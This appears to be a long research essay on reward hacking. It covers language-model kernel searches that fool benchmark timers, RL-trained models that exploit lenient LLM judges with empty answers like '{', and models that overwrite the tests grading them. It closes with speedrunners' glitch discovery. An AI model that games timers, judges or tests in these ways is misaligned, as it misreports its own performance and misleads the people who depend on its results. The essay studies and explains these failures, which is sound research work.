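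Some tasks were themselves flawed because their correct outputs were so small that rounding errors could exceed them. If a test accepts errors of up to 0.00001 and every correct output is smaller than that, a kernel that returns only zeros passes. Lange and colleagues built a stricter benchmark that varies the inputs and starting conditions. On it, their best kernels were up to 2.5 times as fast as the standard ones.

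In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a timing exploit on the same 250 tasks. Each prompt showed a language model two earlier programs with their scores, as in evolutionary search, and a policy gradient method trained the model on the speed of the programs it wrote. In their first version, 82 of the 250 programs (32.8%) exploited the timer, giving a reported overall speed-up of 18 times.

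A graphics chip can work through several queues of instructions, called streams, at once. The benchmark KernelBench started and stopped its clock on the main stream. The generated programs created extra streams and put work on them, so the clock could stop before the work was done. If a calculation takes 10 milliseconds but the main stream finishes after half a millisecond, the benchmark records a 20-fold speed-up although nothing has become faster. Li and colleagues found that instructions in the prompt were not enough to prevent this, and they changed the timer to wait for every stream.

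Other programs made the task smaller or reused stored answers. Some returned an object that did its calculation only when the test compared it with the correct answer, after timing had ended. GitHub users spotted this exploit, just as an outsider had exposed the exploit in Sakana AI's kernels.

A large speed-up can be legitimate. One KernelBench task is to multiply a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere off its diagonal, by another matrix. If the diagonal matrix is N × N and the other has M columns, the standard kernel does a full matrix multiplication in about N² × M steps. Multiplying each row of the second matrix by the matching diagonal entry gives the same answer in N × M steps. CUDA-L1 found this shortcut, which was 64 times as fast. To tell such a result from a false one, someone has to read the code or test it under conditions that the search could not exploit.

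### How one false score can take over

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) warns that in an evolutionary search, one program with an inflated score can be chosen as a parent so often that its exploit spreads through the population. This could happen quickly under the paper's own settings. The search divided the population into five groups of up to five programs, and 70% of the time it chose a parent from the top 20% of a group. In a group of five, the top 20% is a single program, so the highest scorer became the parent of about 70% of the group's new programs.

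If a false score is high enough, any descendant that keeps the exploit also outranks every program without one, and these descendants can soon fill the group. After every 50 new programs, the search copied the highest-scoring ones into neighboring groups, so the exploit could reach all five groups within 200 programs. By comparison, the Q*bert program gave its best variant only 8.2% of the weight in each update, however high that variant scored.

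Ishibashi and colleagues added a check to their system, called Vesper. After a program receives its score, a second AI agent reads the code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. The system doesn't let flagged programs become parents.

They tested this on the problem of packing 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1, where the score is the sum of the circles' radii. The best known results are around 2.636. No valid packing can score above 2.88, because the circles' total area cannot exceed 1, and for a given total area the sum of the radii is largest when all the circles are equal:

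sum of radii ≤ √(26/π) ≈ 2.88

The table shows runs in which the agents had no access to a database of earlier attempts. Each row covers two runs. For the runs without the check, the researchers afterward discarded any score above 3.

| Model writing the programs | Second agent's check | Highest score recorded | Highest after discarding | Programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | On | 2.63599 | 2.63599 | 7.8% |
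| GPT-5.2-Codex | Off | Over 10 billion | 2.63599 | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | On | 2.62721 | 2.62721 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Off | 2.63586 | 2.63586 | – |

The check kept absurd scores out of the results, but it's less clear that it improved the search. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that it helped with the stronger model, yet the best remaining score was the same with and without it. When the agents could consult the database, the stronger model did worse with the check (2.63110) than without it (2.63599), and the second agent flagged 16.6% of its programs. The search may have found its best valid packings before the exploits spread, or valid packings may have survived in some of the groups. With two runs per setting, it is hard to tell.

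For this problem, a cap at 2.88 would also have caught the ten-billion scores. It would miss a false score of 2.7, which would still beat every valid packing and could take over just as easily. The second agent could catch that score, but only if it recognizes the exploit. Researchers could also score the programs on tasks not used in the search, as *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* did in a large study of kernel and algorithm optimization.

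### How much comes from the language model

GenProg had no built-in knowledge of sorting or tests. A language model may already have knowledge of how timers, memory and test programs work, so an exploit it writes could come more from that knowledge than from the search. There is evidence that both knowledge and search matter for finding good solutions, though most of it doesn't concern exploits.

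*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two simpler methods on nine mathematical problems. The first sampled many independent programs from a language model and kept the best, and it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The second prompted the model with earlier programs that had run successfully, chosen at random regardless of score, and it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem. ShinkaEvolve ran only once on each problem, so luck could have affected individual results.

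The knowledge people supply also affects the results. ShinkaEvolve reached the same good circle packing in all three runs with expert hints in the prompt, but in only one of three with minimal hints. Reformulating one problem improved the best bound from 0.3521 to 0.3482 for all three methods, while searching within the old formulation had improved it only from 0.3523 to 0.3521.

*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) disputes that simple sampling is enough. It notes that the simple methods didn't consistently beat both AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve in any area, and reports better results from a form of hill climbing that leaves the language model unchanged. Li and colleagues also compared unchanged models with and without evolutionary search on KernelBench. The table gives the average speed-up, counting failed programs as zero.

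| Model | Without evolution | With evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.23 | 1.18 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.34 | 1.32 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.73 | 1.35 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.88 | 1.41 |

The gains from evolution are large, and largest for the models that did worst without it. Much of the improvement came from producing working programs for more tasks. Llama produced a working program for 68 of the 250 tasks without evolution and 247 with it. Unless the models had the same number of attempts in both cases, part of the gain also came from trying more often.

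Vesper's results are the most direct evidence about exploits. The search was the same for both models, but only the stronger one produced programs that the second agent flagged. This suggests that the model's ability mattered more than the amount of search, although the comparison covers only one problem and two models from the same company. Vesper's agents could read the files in their workspace and run the evaluation themselves, so they could look for a weakness before writing any code, whereas GenProg could only try an edit and see its score.

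A language model can also write several lines of an exploit in one step. To evade the KernelBench timer, a program must create a new stream, send the calculation there and still return the right answer. A search that changes one random statement at a time would probably gain nothing until all these parts were in place. A model trained on a lot of graphics code can write them together, and once one such program scores highly, evolutionary search can give it to the model as an example to build on. CUDA-L1 trained the model itself on the scores, as in reinforcement learning against language-model judges, so a trick that worked on one task could become more likely on others.

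## A small language model trained against a flawed judge

A language model trained on scores for its own answers can learn an exploit in small steps, as long as it sometimes produces the exploit by chance. Lyu and colleagues measured how often this has to happen. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The only reward came from a second language model, the judge, which compared each answer with the correct one and accepted or rejected it.

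Some judges accept answers that contain no mathematics. The small model almost never wrote such answers on its own, so the researchers added some to its earlier training. The experiment therefore shows which exploits spread once a model produces them regularly. Equally important, it shows that this model didn't find these exploits without that help.

### Eight answers per problem

The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), is a policy gradient method. The model writes eight answers to each problem, and each answer receives a reward r of 1 if the judge accepts it and 0 if not. GRPO then compares each answer with the other answers to the same problem:

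advantage = (r − average reward in the group) / standard deviation in the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage slightly more probable and answers with a negative advantage slightly less probable. If the judge accepts one answer out of eight, that answer has an advantage of 2.47 and the others have −0.35 each. If it accepts six, each accepted answer has an advantage of only 0.54. If it accepts all eight or none, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on training.

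Each step used 32 problems, so the model wrote 256 answers per step and 76,800 in a run of 300 steps.

### What the judges accept

Lyu and colleagues studied 14 kinds of empty answer. Some are a single symbol, such as "{", or an opening like "Thought process:" with nothing after it. Others assert that the answer is correct, imitate a system notice, or consist of random characters. The researchers tried one example of each kind on 471 problems and recorded how often each judge accepted it.

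A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to whether it has these flaws. R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B is a version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B trained further to check answers. This training raised its accuracy on the small model's ordinary answers from 93.3% to 97.9%, but it now accepts "{" on 63% of problems, up from 13%, and "Thought process:" on 61%, up from 37%. A larger judge isn't necessarily harder to fool either. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a much larger judge from 2026, accepts "{" on 84.7% of problems, while the tiny xVerify-0.5B-I accepts each of the 14 examples on at most 0.4%.

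### Exposure

Lyu and colleagues combine a judge's acceptance rate with the rate at which the model writes a pattern. They call the result exposure, the expected number of rewarded instances of a pattern per training step at the start:

exposure = answers per step × share of answers with the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts

If 4% of the answers consist of "{" and the judge accepts 60% of those, the exposure is 256 × 0.04 × 0.6, or about 6 per step.

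To vary the middle factor, how often the model wrote each pattern, the researchers first trained the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with empty ones. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They trained three versions of the model and rotated the percentages so that each pattern appeared once at each level. The judges stayed the same, so any difference between versions had to come from that rate. They measured the rate for each version and recorded every exposure before the main training began.

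The 36 main runs used seven judges. Twenty-four runs covered every combination of four judges, the three versions and two sets of problems, one hard and one easy. Nine more tested the other three judges on hard problems, and three controls used a model whose earlier training contained no empty answers. A pattern counted as having taken off when its share of wrong but accepted test answers rose by at least five percentage points and stayed up at the next test.

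### Which pattern took off first

Patterns took off in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the first pattern to take off had the highest exposure, which is its acceptance rate multiplied by how often the model wrote it. That pattern had the highest acceptance rate in only six of the 12 runs, and was the one the model wrote most often in only two. In five, it led on neither.

Exposure has a smaller lead over the acceptance rate alone on the easier question of whether a pattern takes off at all. In the 24 runs with the first four judges, exposure correctly ranks a pattern that took off against one that didn't 97.4% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the acceptance rate. So a list of what a judge accepts already separates most of the dangerous patterns from the harmless ones, and exposure is most useful for predicting which will take off first.

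Six further runs tested the product more directly. Each model had only two seeded patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of its examples. The researchers chose pairs in which the model wrote one pattern more often but the judge accepted the other more often. The pattern with the higher exposure took off first in all six runs. The table shows one run for each pair.

| Pair | Pattern | Share of answers | Judge accepts | Exposure | Took off at step |
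|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Claim to have used "advanced algorithms" | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | 60 |
| A | Claim that theorems prove the answer | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | – |
| B | "{" | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | 40 |
| B | "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | 50 |
| C | Claim that theorems prove the answer | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | 60 |
| C | Fake system notice | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | – |

In the main runs, a pattern was rewarded between 234 and 804 times before it took off, and the number of steps this took was roughly inversely proportional to its exposure. The researchers' fitted curve predicts about 138 steps at an exposure of 2 and 68 steps at an exposure of 4. Patterns in the two-pattern runs took off somewhat sooner than the curve predicts.

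The first exploit to spread is not always the best one. In the run shown for pair B, "Thought process:" began to spread ten steps after "{" and had replaced it by the end, since the judge accepts it more often. In pair A, the claim about theorems also had the higher acceptance rate, but the model had stopped writing it by the time it could have replaced the first exploit. Training stayed with the weaker exploit, much as baiting Coily in Q*bert could keep a player from ever reaching the blinking platforms.

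Blocking a single exploit achieved little. When the researchers repeated two runs with a rule that rejected the winning pattern, another pattern began to spread rapidly only 10 steps later than the original had in one run and 20 steps later in the other. The search for low-energy carbon structures had also found a new flaw after the physicists repaired the old one.

### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

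The hard problems were those the model had originally solved once or twice in eight attempts, and the easy ones those it had solved five to seven times. No pattern took off in any run on easy problems, even at exposures as high as 9.4. Seven of the 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the set of problems had an exploit on the hard set alone.

The size of the advantage partly explains this. At the start of training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of all answers to hard problems, so an accepted answer typically had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems they accepted 61% to 67%, so the typical advantage was 0.7 to 0.8.

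An exploit also has to do better than the model's ordinary answers. Suppose a judge accepts "{" on 63% of problems. That is far above an average acceptance rate of 21%, so "{" gains on most other answers to a hard problem. It gains nothing where the judge accepts 64% of answers anyway. Lyu and colleagues tried a second score that takes this into account:

p × (a − q) / √(q(1 − q))

Here p is the share of answers with the pattern, a is how often the judge accepts those answers, and q is how often the judge accepts the starting model's answers in general. This score separates the patterns that spread from the others 99.3% of the time, better than exposure does. Similarly, the hide-and-seek seekers benefited from fetching a ramp only after simple chasing had stopped working.

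The two sets of problems also came from different sources in different proportions, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap.

### What happened without seeding

Before any seeding, the researchers had collected 174,760 answers from the original model. Only 19 of them fell into any of the 14 categories. Even if a judge accepted every one, the exposure of all the patterns together would be

256 × 19 / 174,760 ≈ 0.028 per step

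The lowest exposure at which any pattern took off in the main runs was 1.92, about 70 times higher. No pattern took off within 300 steps in the three control runs, which used hard problems and the most vulnerable of the first four judges. Patterns took off in all three matching seeded runs.

A longer run might have ended differently, and the figures allow a rough estimate. The fewest rewards that any pattern in the main runs collected before taking off was 234. At 0.028 per step, collecting that many would take

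234 / 0.028 ≈ 8,400 steps

That is 28 times the length of the actual runs, or about 2.2 million answers, similar to the number of games in a Q*bert run. The estimate is generous because it assumes the judge accepts everything and it counts 14 different patterns as one. With 804 rewards, the upper end of the range, the wait would be about 29,000 steps.

The estimate could also be far too long, because it assumes a constant rate, while every reward makes the pattern slightly more common. If the patterns' share of answers doubled every 50 steps, it would grow 64-fold in 300 steps, and a run would contain about 125 empty answers, compared with about eight at a constant rate. Lyu and colleagues report five empty answers in one run of the original model against the judge that accepts "{" on 63% of problems. That count shows no sign of growth, although a slower increase could have gone unnoticed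 with so few cases.

After seeding at a 4% dose, a pattern made up about 4% of the model's answers, several hundred times the natural share of all 14 patterns combined. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't imitate ordinary training data or the way a pattern might emerge by itself. They tested only one small model on one kind of problem, and the 12 main runs with exploitation started from only three seeded versions of it. Their test of whether a higher dose makes exploitation more likely narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). They also looked only for known kinds of empty answer, and warn that larger models may find others.

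### Exploits that arose without seeding

In other experiments, models found exploits that no one had planted. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports one such experiment with R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, the same judge that the unseeded model above failed to exploit. The model being trained learned to answer with "{" or with long strings of meaningless text, and training eventually collapsed. Gupta and Joshi (2026) report in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that the judge's rewards diverged from those of a more reliable grader near step 450. Lyu and colleagues stopped at step 300. The set-ups differ, so the step counts aren't directly comparable, but 300 steps may be too few to show that a judge is safe.

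Gupta and Joshi describe similar cases with other judges. In one experiment, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly onto empty answers that became fixed within about 170 steps. In another, the words "Thought Process:" came to make up 94% of a model's answers. They also summarize Countdown-Code, by Khalifa and colleagues, in which a model could overwrite the tests that graded it. Two of eight models learned to do this without any examples. When the researchers first primed six models by training them on solutions of which 1.2% contained such cheating, two began to cheat within 100 steps. Priming didn't clearly raise the proportion of models that cheated, but real performance collapsed in the primed cheaters, whereas it only stopped improving in the unprimed ones.

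Luck and the choice of model evidently matter a lot. Gupta and Joshi note that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, so these figures may not hold for other families.

Some unseeded exploits were close to what the model already did. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why a program allowed or blocked requests. Each request has ten features, and the explanation should cite the ones that determined the decision. The researchers could calculate the correct score exactly, but they trained some models on a flawed score that checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. The flawed score doesn't penalize irrelevant features, so an explanation that cites all ten always passes.

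After 150 steps, the flawed score had reached 0.94, while the true score had fallen from 0.73 to 0.67. One late explanation cited eight features when three would have been enough. Training could reward this exploit in small steps, because the model already cited several features and each extra one improves the chance that the list is sufficient. No one had to teach it an unusual answer such as "{". Training on the exact score instead raised the true score to an average of 0.87.

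*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) describes a different kind of shortcut. The models had to find a rule that explains why some trains go east, for example that every eastbound train has a red car. The checker tested only whether the model's output gave each train the right direction. Models trained against this checker learned to list the eastbound trains by name, which required little more than copying from the question.

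The researchers trained two copies of a model, changing only the checker used in training. The second checker also tested each output on the same puzzle with the trains renamed, so a real rule still worked but a list of names failed. In the model trained on the weak checker, the gap between the two checkers' scores grew from about step 250, according to Gupta and Joshi. The gap stayed near zero in the other model. Helff and colleagues also tested finished models. GPT-5-mini produced no such shortcuts at its lowest reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high, so exploitation increased with computation per answer.

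*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes training an assistant to find information in simulated phone apps. The assistant learned to fill its final message with increasingly complex code-like text that contained no answer, and the language-model judge accepted it. The growing complexity suggests gradual improvement, although the paper does not report the number of runs or steps. Adding a check on the style of messages stopped the exploit.

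### Flaws that training did not exploit

Training can reward wrong answers from the first step without making them more common. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, used GRPO to train three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on programming tasks, rewarding programs that passed the roughly three tests supplied with each task. Before training, about 15% of the programs that passed these tests failed a much larger set. In the main model, 14.5% of rewarded programs failed the larger set in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Longer runs of 800 steps with the other two models showed no increase either. Closer inspection confirmed that about half of the main model's rewarded programs that failed the larger set were wrong. The other failures mostly reflected faults in the larger set or disputes over what the task required.

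Counted by rewards alone, these errors had ample exposure. But when a wrong program and a correct one appeared in the same group, both passed and earned the same reward, so GRPO gave the wrong one no advantage. The errors also varied, and Zhang found no two alike among 55 wrong programs from the most persistent source of errors. A mistake that passes the tests for one task will probably earn nothing on the next, whereas a "{" can earn a reward on thousands of problems. Exposure seems to predict exploitation only when the model can repeat a pattern across many problems and the pattern earns more reward than its honest attempts.

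Whether a model exploits a flaw also depends on how reliably the flaw works. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes arithmetic experiments with deliberately faulty checkers. One accepted any wrong answer that contained the word "python." Gupta and Joshi report that the model's success rate ended at 0.6% under this checker, compared with 85.6% under a correct one. When the faulty checker accepted such answers only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely. At 50%, the model didn't exploit the flaw at all.

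Two of the flawed scores that Arunkumar and colleagues tried also failed to produce an exploit. A language-model judge made errors, but it still ranked better explanations above worse ones, so it did no harm. Another score checked only whether the model stated the right decision, which it almost always did. Nearly every answer therefore earned the same reward, the advantages were zero in 137 of 150 steps, and the model learned almost nothing.

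Flaws in real tests are common enough that the outcome often depends on whether the model can find them. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked language models to write faulty repairs that would still pass the tests for 49 software tasks. With the same tests and instructions, Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on an average of 57.8%. Both models could see the task description and some of the tests, and were told to find a gap. A model in GRPO training isn't told to look for gaps and has to find one by chance.

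## How speedrunners find glitches in video games

Speedrunners try to finish a video game as fast as possible, and they deliberately look for glitches, which are faults in a game that a player can trigger. They search games that people have played for decades, and they often record who found each glitch and how. Many speedrunning categories fix only where the run has to end, such as at the closing credits, so players can use a glitch that skips most of the game. The game's designers might call this an exploit, but players in these categories consider it a success.

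In tool-assisted play, the player works in an emulator, a program that imitates a console. The player saves the exact state of the game, advances it one frame at a time (usually a sixtieth of a second), tries some button presses, and returns to the save if they don't help. The finished run is a list of the buttons pressed on each frame, which other players can replay, copy and alter. Rock Paper Shotgun's *How Tool-Assisted Speedrunning Reveals The Inner-Life Of Video Games* reports that a single movement can take up to 12 hours of work.

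Speedrunners do much of this by hill climbing by hand, making small changes to a list of button presses. *Submission #6432* (Doomsday31415, BrunoVisnadi and Masterjun, 2019) presents a run of Super Mario World that was eight frames, or 0.13 seconds, faster than the previous best. But the run lasts only 41.68 seconds because it uses a glitch that players didn't find by saving a few frames at a time.

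### The credits warp in Super Mario World

Nintendo released Super Mario World in Japan on November 21, 1990, according to Glitch City Wiki's *Super Mario World*. By December 2011, a player called anta had found a glitch, known as a credits warp, that could skip from the second level straight to the ending. It is an example of arbitrary code execution, in which a player's actions write data that the console then runs as a program.

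Anta published only the list of inputs and some notes in Japanese. A group of tool-assisted players on Skype had to work out for themselves what had happened, by exploring the game's memory and writing small scripts. Masterjun (2011), in *Submission #3413*, explains the result. The player rides Yoshi, a dinosaur that can hold objects in his mouth, and makes him spit out an object that doesn't exist. The game tries to store the object's horizontal position in a table that begins at memory address 228. The missing object has the number 255, so the game writes to address

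228 + 255 = 483

which lies far beyond the table. The likely cause of the Q*bert bug is a similar write past the end of a list. Here, address 483 belongs to the stack, where the processor keeps track of which part of the program to return to. With a false entry there, the processor goes to the wrong place and runs a list of screen positions as if they were instructions.

Those positions and three values from the game's random number generator had to form a working program. The generator had to change 1,197 times to reach the right values. It changes three times whenever a stranded fish bounces on the floor, so Masterjun let fish bounce 396 times and got the other nine changes from enemies that appeared.

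In *Submission #3957*, Masterjun (2013) planned the next version backward from the goal of running a single instruction. This instruction, which consists of the numbers 76, 24 and 66, tells the processor to continue at the address where the console stores the state of the controllers. The player could then enter any program by pressing buttons.

The game stores four numbers for each piece of an object on the screen: its horizontal position, its vertical position, the number of its image, and some properties. The numbers 76, 24 and 66, in that order, also form an instruction to jump to the controller data. A player can change the two positions by moving the object but has almost no control over the image, so Masterjun needed an object whose image number was already 66. The P-switch, a button that Mario can carry, has that image number, and it forms the instruction when it is at horizontal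 position 76 and vertical position 24.

Masterjun still had to get the P-switch into the right place in memory. The game puts each new object in the highest free slot, and he needed the P-switch in a low one, so he filled five higher slots with Yoshis, which stay in memory when they leave the screen. But he also needed a mushroom, which would have appeared beside the wrong Yoshi with several around, so he then had to get rid of four of them.

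An earlier run by antaasas had used the same glitch but depended on a bug in the emulator. Masterjun's version also works on a real console. The table compares three published versions, and the last column shows how often the makers went back to a saved state.

| Submitted | How the program goes astray | What the console runs as code | Time | Reloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2011 | Yoshi spits out an object that doesn't exist | Screen positions | 2:36.40 | 7,130 |
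| April 2013 | A stunned block releases an object that doesn't exist | Screen positions, then controller buttons | 1:39.74 | 45,875 |
| June 2019 | Yoshi eats an enemy that he shouldn't be able to eat | Controller buttons | 0:41.68 | 23,139 |

According to TASVideos' *Publication History of Super Mario World*, the fastest run in the game's "warps" category takes 9:54.35 and reaches the ending without code execution. Most of the difference comes from the choice of glitch.

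### Eating an enemy that nobody can eat

Masterjun introduced the glitch behind the 2019 run in a run from May 2014. It works as follows.

1. Yoshi catches a coin with his tongue, and Mario grabs the same coin before Yoshi swallows it. The game still treats Yoshi as holding something, but the memory slot for that object is now empty.
2. An enemy called Chargin' Chuck appears at that moment and takes the empty slot, so the game treats Yoshi as holding Chuck.
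3. When Yoshi swallows something, the game checks whether it was a power-up, such as a mushroom. Chuck's data includes the power-up mark. It had never mattered, because Yoshi normally can't eat him.
4. The game tries to run the routine for this power-up. No such routine exists, and the processor jumps to an address that isn't connected to any memory.
5. A read from an unconnected address returns whatever value the processor last handled. The processor runs this value as an instruction, which leaves another value behind, and so on. Some of the values come from the buttons the player is holding, so the player can influence where the chain leads.
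6. The chain ends at the controller data. Three frames of button presses then switch the game to its credits.

In step 5, the processor repeats one harmless instruction many times, then hits another that stops the game's regular interruptions, one of which would otherwise have sent it back to the start. Doomsday31415 and colleagues call this a "miracle". A player called oddboo explains why it happens in a February 2026 note in TASVideos' *User Files for Super Mario World*. The repeated instruction is 11111000 in binary. The processor reaches an address where only the last two bits have a connection, and both read as 1. This produces 11111011, the instruction the run needs.

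Oddboo applied the same reasoning to other partly connected addresses and listed about 20 new places a player could make the processor jump to. Anyone who knows the rule can work out such jumps on paper before trying them in the game. In August 2025, oddboo had also published a different way to start the warp, which took 2,549 frames, compared with 2,505 for the record. Oddboo shared the input file and a list of ideas, hoping others could find the missing 45 frames.

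People can also perform the credits warp by hand. In January 2015, the player SethBling did it on an unmodified console in 5 minutes and 59.6 seconds. He moved objects to exact positions, and the console ran their horizontal positions as instructions. Hackaday's *Reprogramming Super Mario World from Inside* (2015) credits the discovery to the player Jeffw356, who had done it on an emulator. Masterjun's tool-assisted run came earlier, so Jeffw356 probably found a version that people could do by hand. Guinness World Records' *Super Mario World 0 exit completed in 41.022 seconds to break record* reports that the runner FURiOUS later cut his time from 1 minute 30 seconds in January 2017 to 41.022 seconds.

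### Super Mario 64 without the jump button

Nintendo released Super Mario 64 in June 1996. The A button makes Mario jump, and for more than 20 years players have tried to finish the game while pressing it as few times as possible. Some aim only to reach the ending, and others to collect all 120 stars.

One obstacle to finishing with no presses was a level called Bowser in the Fire Sea, where Mario normally jumps from a moving platform to a pole. A rounding error in the Wii Virtual Console, Nintendo's emulator for its older games, provided a way past it. The emulator rounds decimal numbers toward zero, so one platform in the level rises very slowly, and a player who stands on it for long enough no longer needs to jump. *Rounding error in Wii VC allows for completion of Super Mario 64*, a forum post by SaucedButLeaking, described the route before anyone had completed it.

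Rounding toward zero can lift a platform only if its height is a negative number. A simplified calculation shows how slow this is. Suppose the height lies between −4,096 and −2,048 units. In the usual format, the numbers that a computer can store in this range are 1/4,096 apart, so each rounding raises the platform by half of that, or 1/8,192 of a unit, on average. With 30 roundings per second, the platform gains

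30 × 3,600 / 8,192 ≈ 13 units per hour

The numbers are twice as dense between −2,048 and −1,024, so the platform would rise only half as fast there. Rounding to the nearest number would push it down about as often as up, so it would stay roughly where it was. In Sims's twitching swimmers, tiny errors in the same direction also added up to a large effect, but a human player has to know about this one to benefit from it, because it takes days of standing on the platform.

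SaucedButLeaking expected the wait to be about eight days. Automaton's *Super Mario 64 was just beaten without pressing the A button* reports that in May 2024 a player called Marbler completed the entire game without the A button in 86 hours and 48 minutes. Marbler told Kotaku, in an interview carried by Gizmodo Australia, that nobody had made a tool-assisted version of the full run first. The community requires tool-assisted runs to replay on a console, and the Wii's emulator makes that nearly impossible for a run this long.

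The rounding error doesn't help players who want all 120 stars. Collecting them all still took at least 13 presses in October 2023, according to Bailey in *After 7 years, the most infamous meme in the history of Mario*. Players had just found a way to collect one star, Watch for Rolling Rocks, without a press. This saved 14 hours but did not lower the total, because the old method needed only a "half" press, in which the player keeps holding the button after an earlier press. GamesRadar+'s *The most infamous challenge in Mario speedrunning has a new strat* describes another new route that cut one level from 26 hours to 59 seconds.

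The challenge has attracted many suggestions from viewers. Rock Paper Shotgun reports that most came from people who knew far less about the game than Scott Buchanan, its best-known player, who publishes as pannenkoek. The exception was Tyler Kehne, a programmer. He discovered what he called parallel universes, which are invisible copies of a level. Super Mario 64 stores Mario's position as a decimal number but looks for floors and walls with a 16-bit whole number, which can take only 65,536 values. If Mario's position is 65,636, the game looks for a floor at

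65,636 − 65,536 = 100

so he can stand on ground that is visible only at position 100. To reach such a place he needs enormous speed.

Kehne's discovery also helped with an older problem. Years earlier, players had modified copies of the game to show that Mario could open an underwater door in the castle moat if he could run there for a single frame. This would let a speedrun skip a boss fight. According to TASVideos, the shape of the castle grounds seemed to rule this out until Kehne identified parallel universes in 2015.

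### Automated search and Scattershot

Trying every possible input sequence is as infeasible here as in the Atari games. Even one button, either held or released on each of 30 frames, gives about a billion sequences.

TASVideos' *Brute-force script for short, well-defined goals* argues that most of these sequences are absurd, because they press and release a button many times to no effect. Suppose the single button may change state at most twice in 30 frames. There are 29 moments at which it could change, and it can start either up or down, so the number of sequences falls from a billion to

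2 × (1 + 29 + 406) = 872

There are 406 ways to choose two moments out of 29. A computer can easily check them all, but only because a person has decided which inputs are worth trying.

Scattershot, a program for Super Mario 64, uses randomized search. Such searches typically divide the possible game states into cells, so that two states with nearly the same position and speed count as one. The program keeps the fastest known route to each cell. It restores the game at one of these cells, tries a short series of random inputs, and records any route that reaches a new cell or reaches a known one sooner. This is local search, since each attempt extends or alters an existing route. But the program also keeps routes to cells that don't look promising yet, so it is less likely than simple hill climbing to get stuck at a local optimum.

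If the cells are too large, the program may treat two different situations as the same and discard the one that would have led to a glitch. If they are too small, it fills its memory with near-duplicates.

In a TASVideos forum thread, a player called RSw wrote that Scattershot had "absolutely rolled TASers" in the level Whomp's Fortress, meaning that it had beaten the makers of tool-assisted runs. This is some evidence that random variation can refine a route better than skilled people can. RSw doesn't say how many trials Scattershot ran, so the post is little help in judging how efficient the search is. The post also doesn't show that Scattershot found a flaw that players hadn't known about.

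### Small gains and sudden ones

The history of speedrunning records gives a picture of how this kind of search progresses. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, found that improvements in world records follow a power law. In a simple version, the gap between the record and the best possible time shrinks in proportion to

n⁻ᵃ

where n is the number of attempts and a is a constant. If a is 0.5 and the gap is 40 seconds after 100 attempts, it falls to 20 seconds after 400 and 10 seconds after 1,600. Each halving takes four times as many attempts as the last.

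Erdil and Sevilla used the pattern to forecast records, and their forecasts were more accurate than a forecast of no improvement (p < 0.00001). Their forecasts were also more accurate than the best moving average, a forecast based on recent changes, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). Erdil and Sevilla also applied the method to machine learning benchmarks and concluded that sudden large improvements were unlikely but possible.

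The original Super Mario Bros., from 1985, shows how small the gains can become. In 2023, the human record was 22 frames slower than the best tool-assisted time, and GamesRadar+'s *The "greatest speedrun accomplishment of all time" is in sight* reports that the gap later fell to four. A more recent record cut it to two frames, a thirtieth of a second. In Super Mario 64, a player called Suigi took the record in all five main categories in November 2024. By early 2026 nobody else had beaten any of them, and he was offering a bounty to anyone who could, according to GamesRadar+'s *$8,000 is on the line for the Super Mario 64 speedrunner*.

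A power law fits this sort of polishing better than it fits the discovery of a glitch. In Super Mario World, the first credits warp cut the time of a run abruptly, and players then went back to saving a few frames at a time. Ever-smaller savings alone could not have taken a run from ten minutes to 41 seconds.

### How far speedrunners are weak, local searchers

The speedrunning community resembles an evolutionary algorithm in that many players vary the same run, publish what works, and copy each other's best routes. Set Side B's *How Super Mario 64 Was Beaten Without The A Button* describes the work on that challenge as a long, iterative process of finding routes and adapting tool-assisted techniques to a real controller.

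Speedrunners, however, know a lot about the games they search. The Q*bert search had only the screen and the score as input, and it played about a million games or more in each run. Masterjun reloaded a saved state 45,875 times for his 2013 run, and each reload replayed only part of a short game. He needed far fewer attempts because he knew which memory addresses mattered and what the processor would do with their contents. Trial and error alone would have had little chance of succeeding, because a P-switch that is almost in the right place saves no time.

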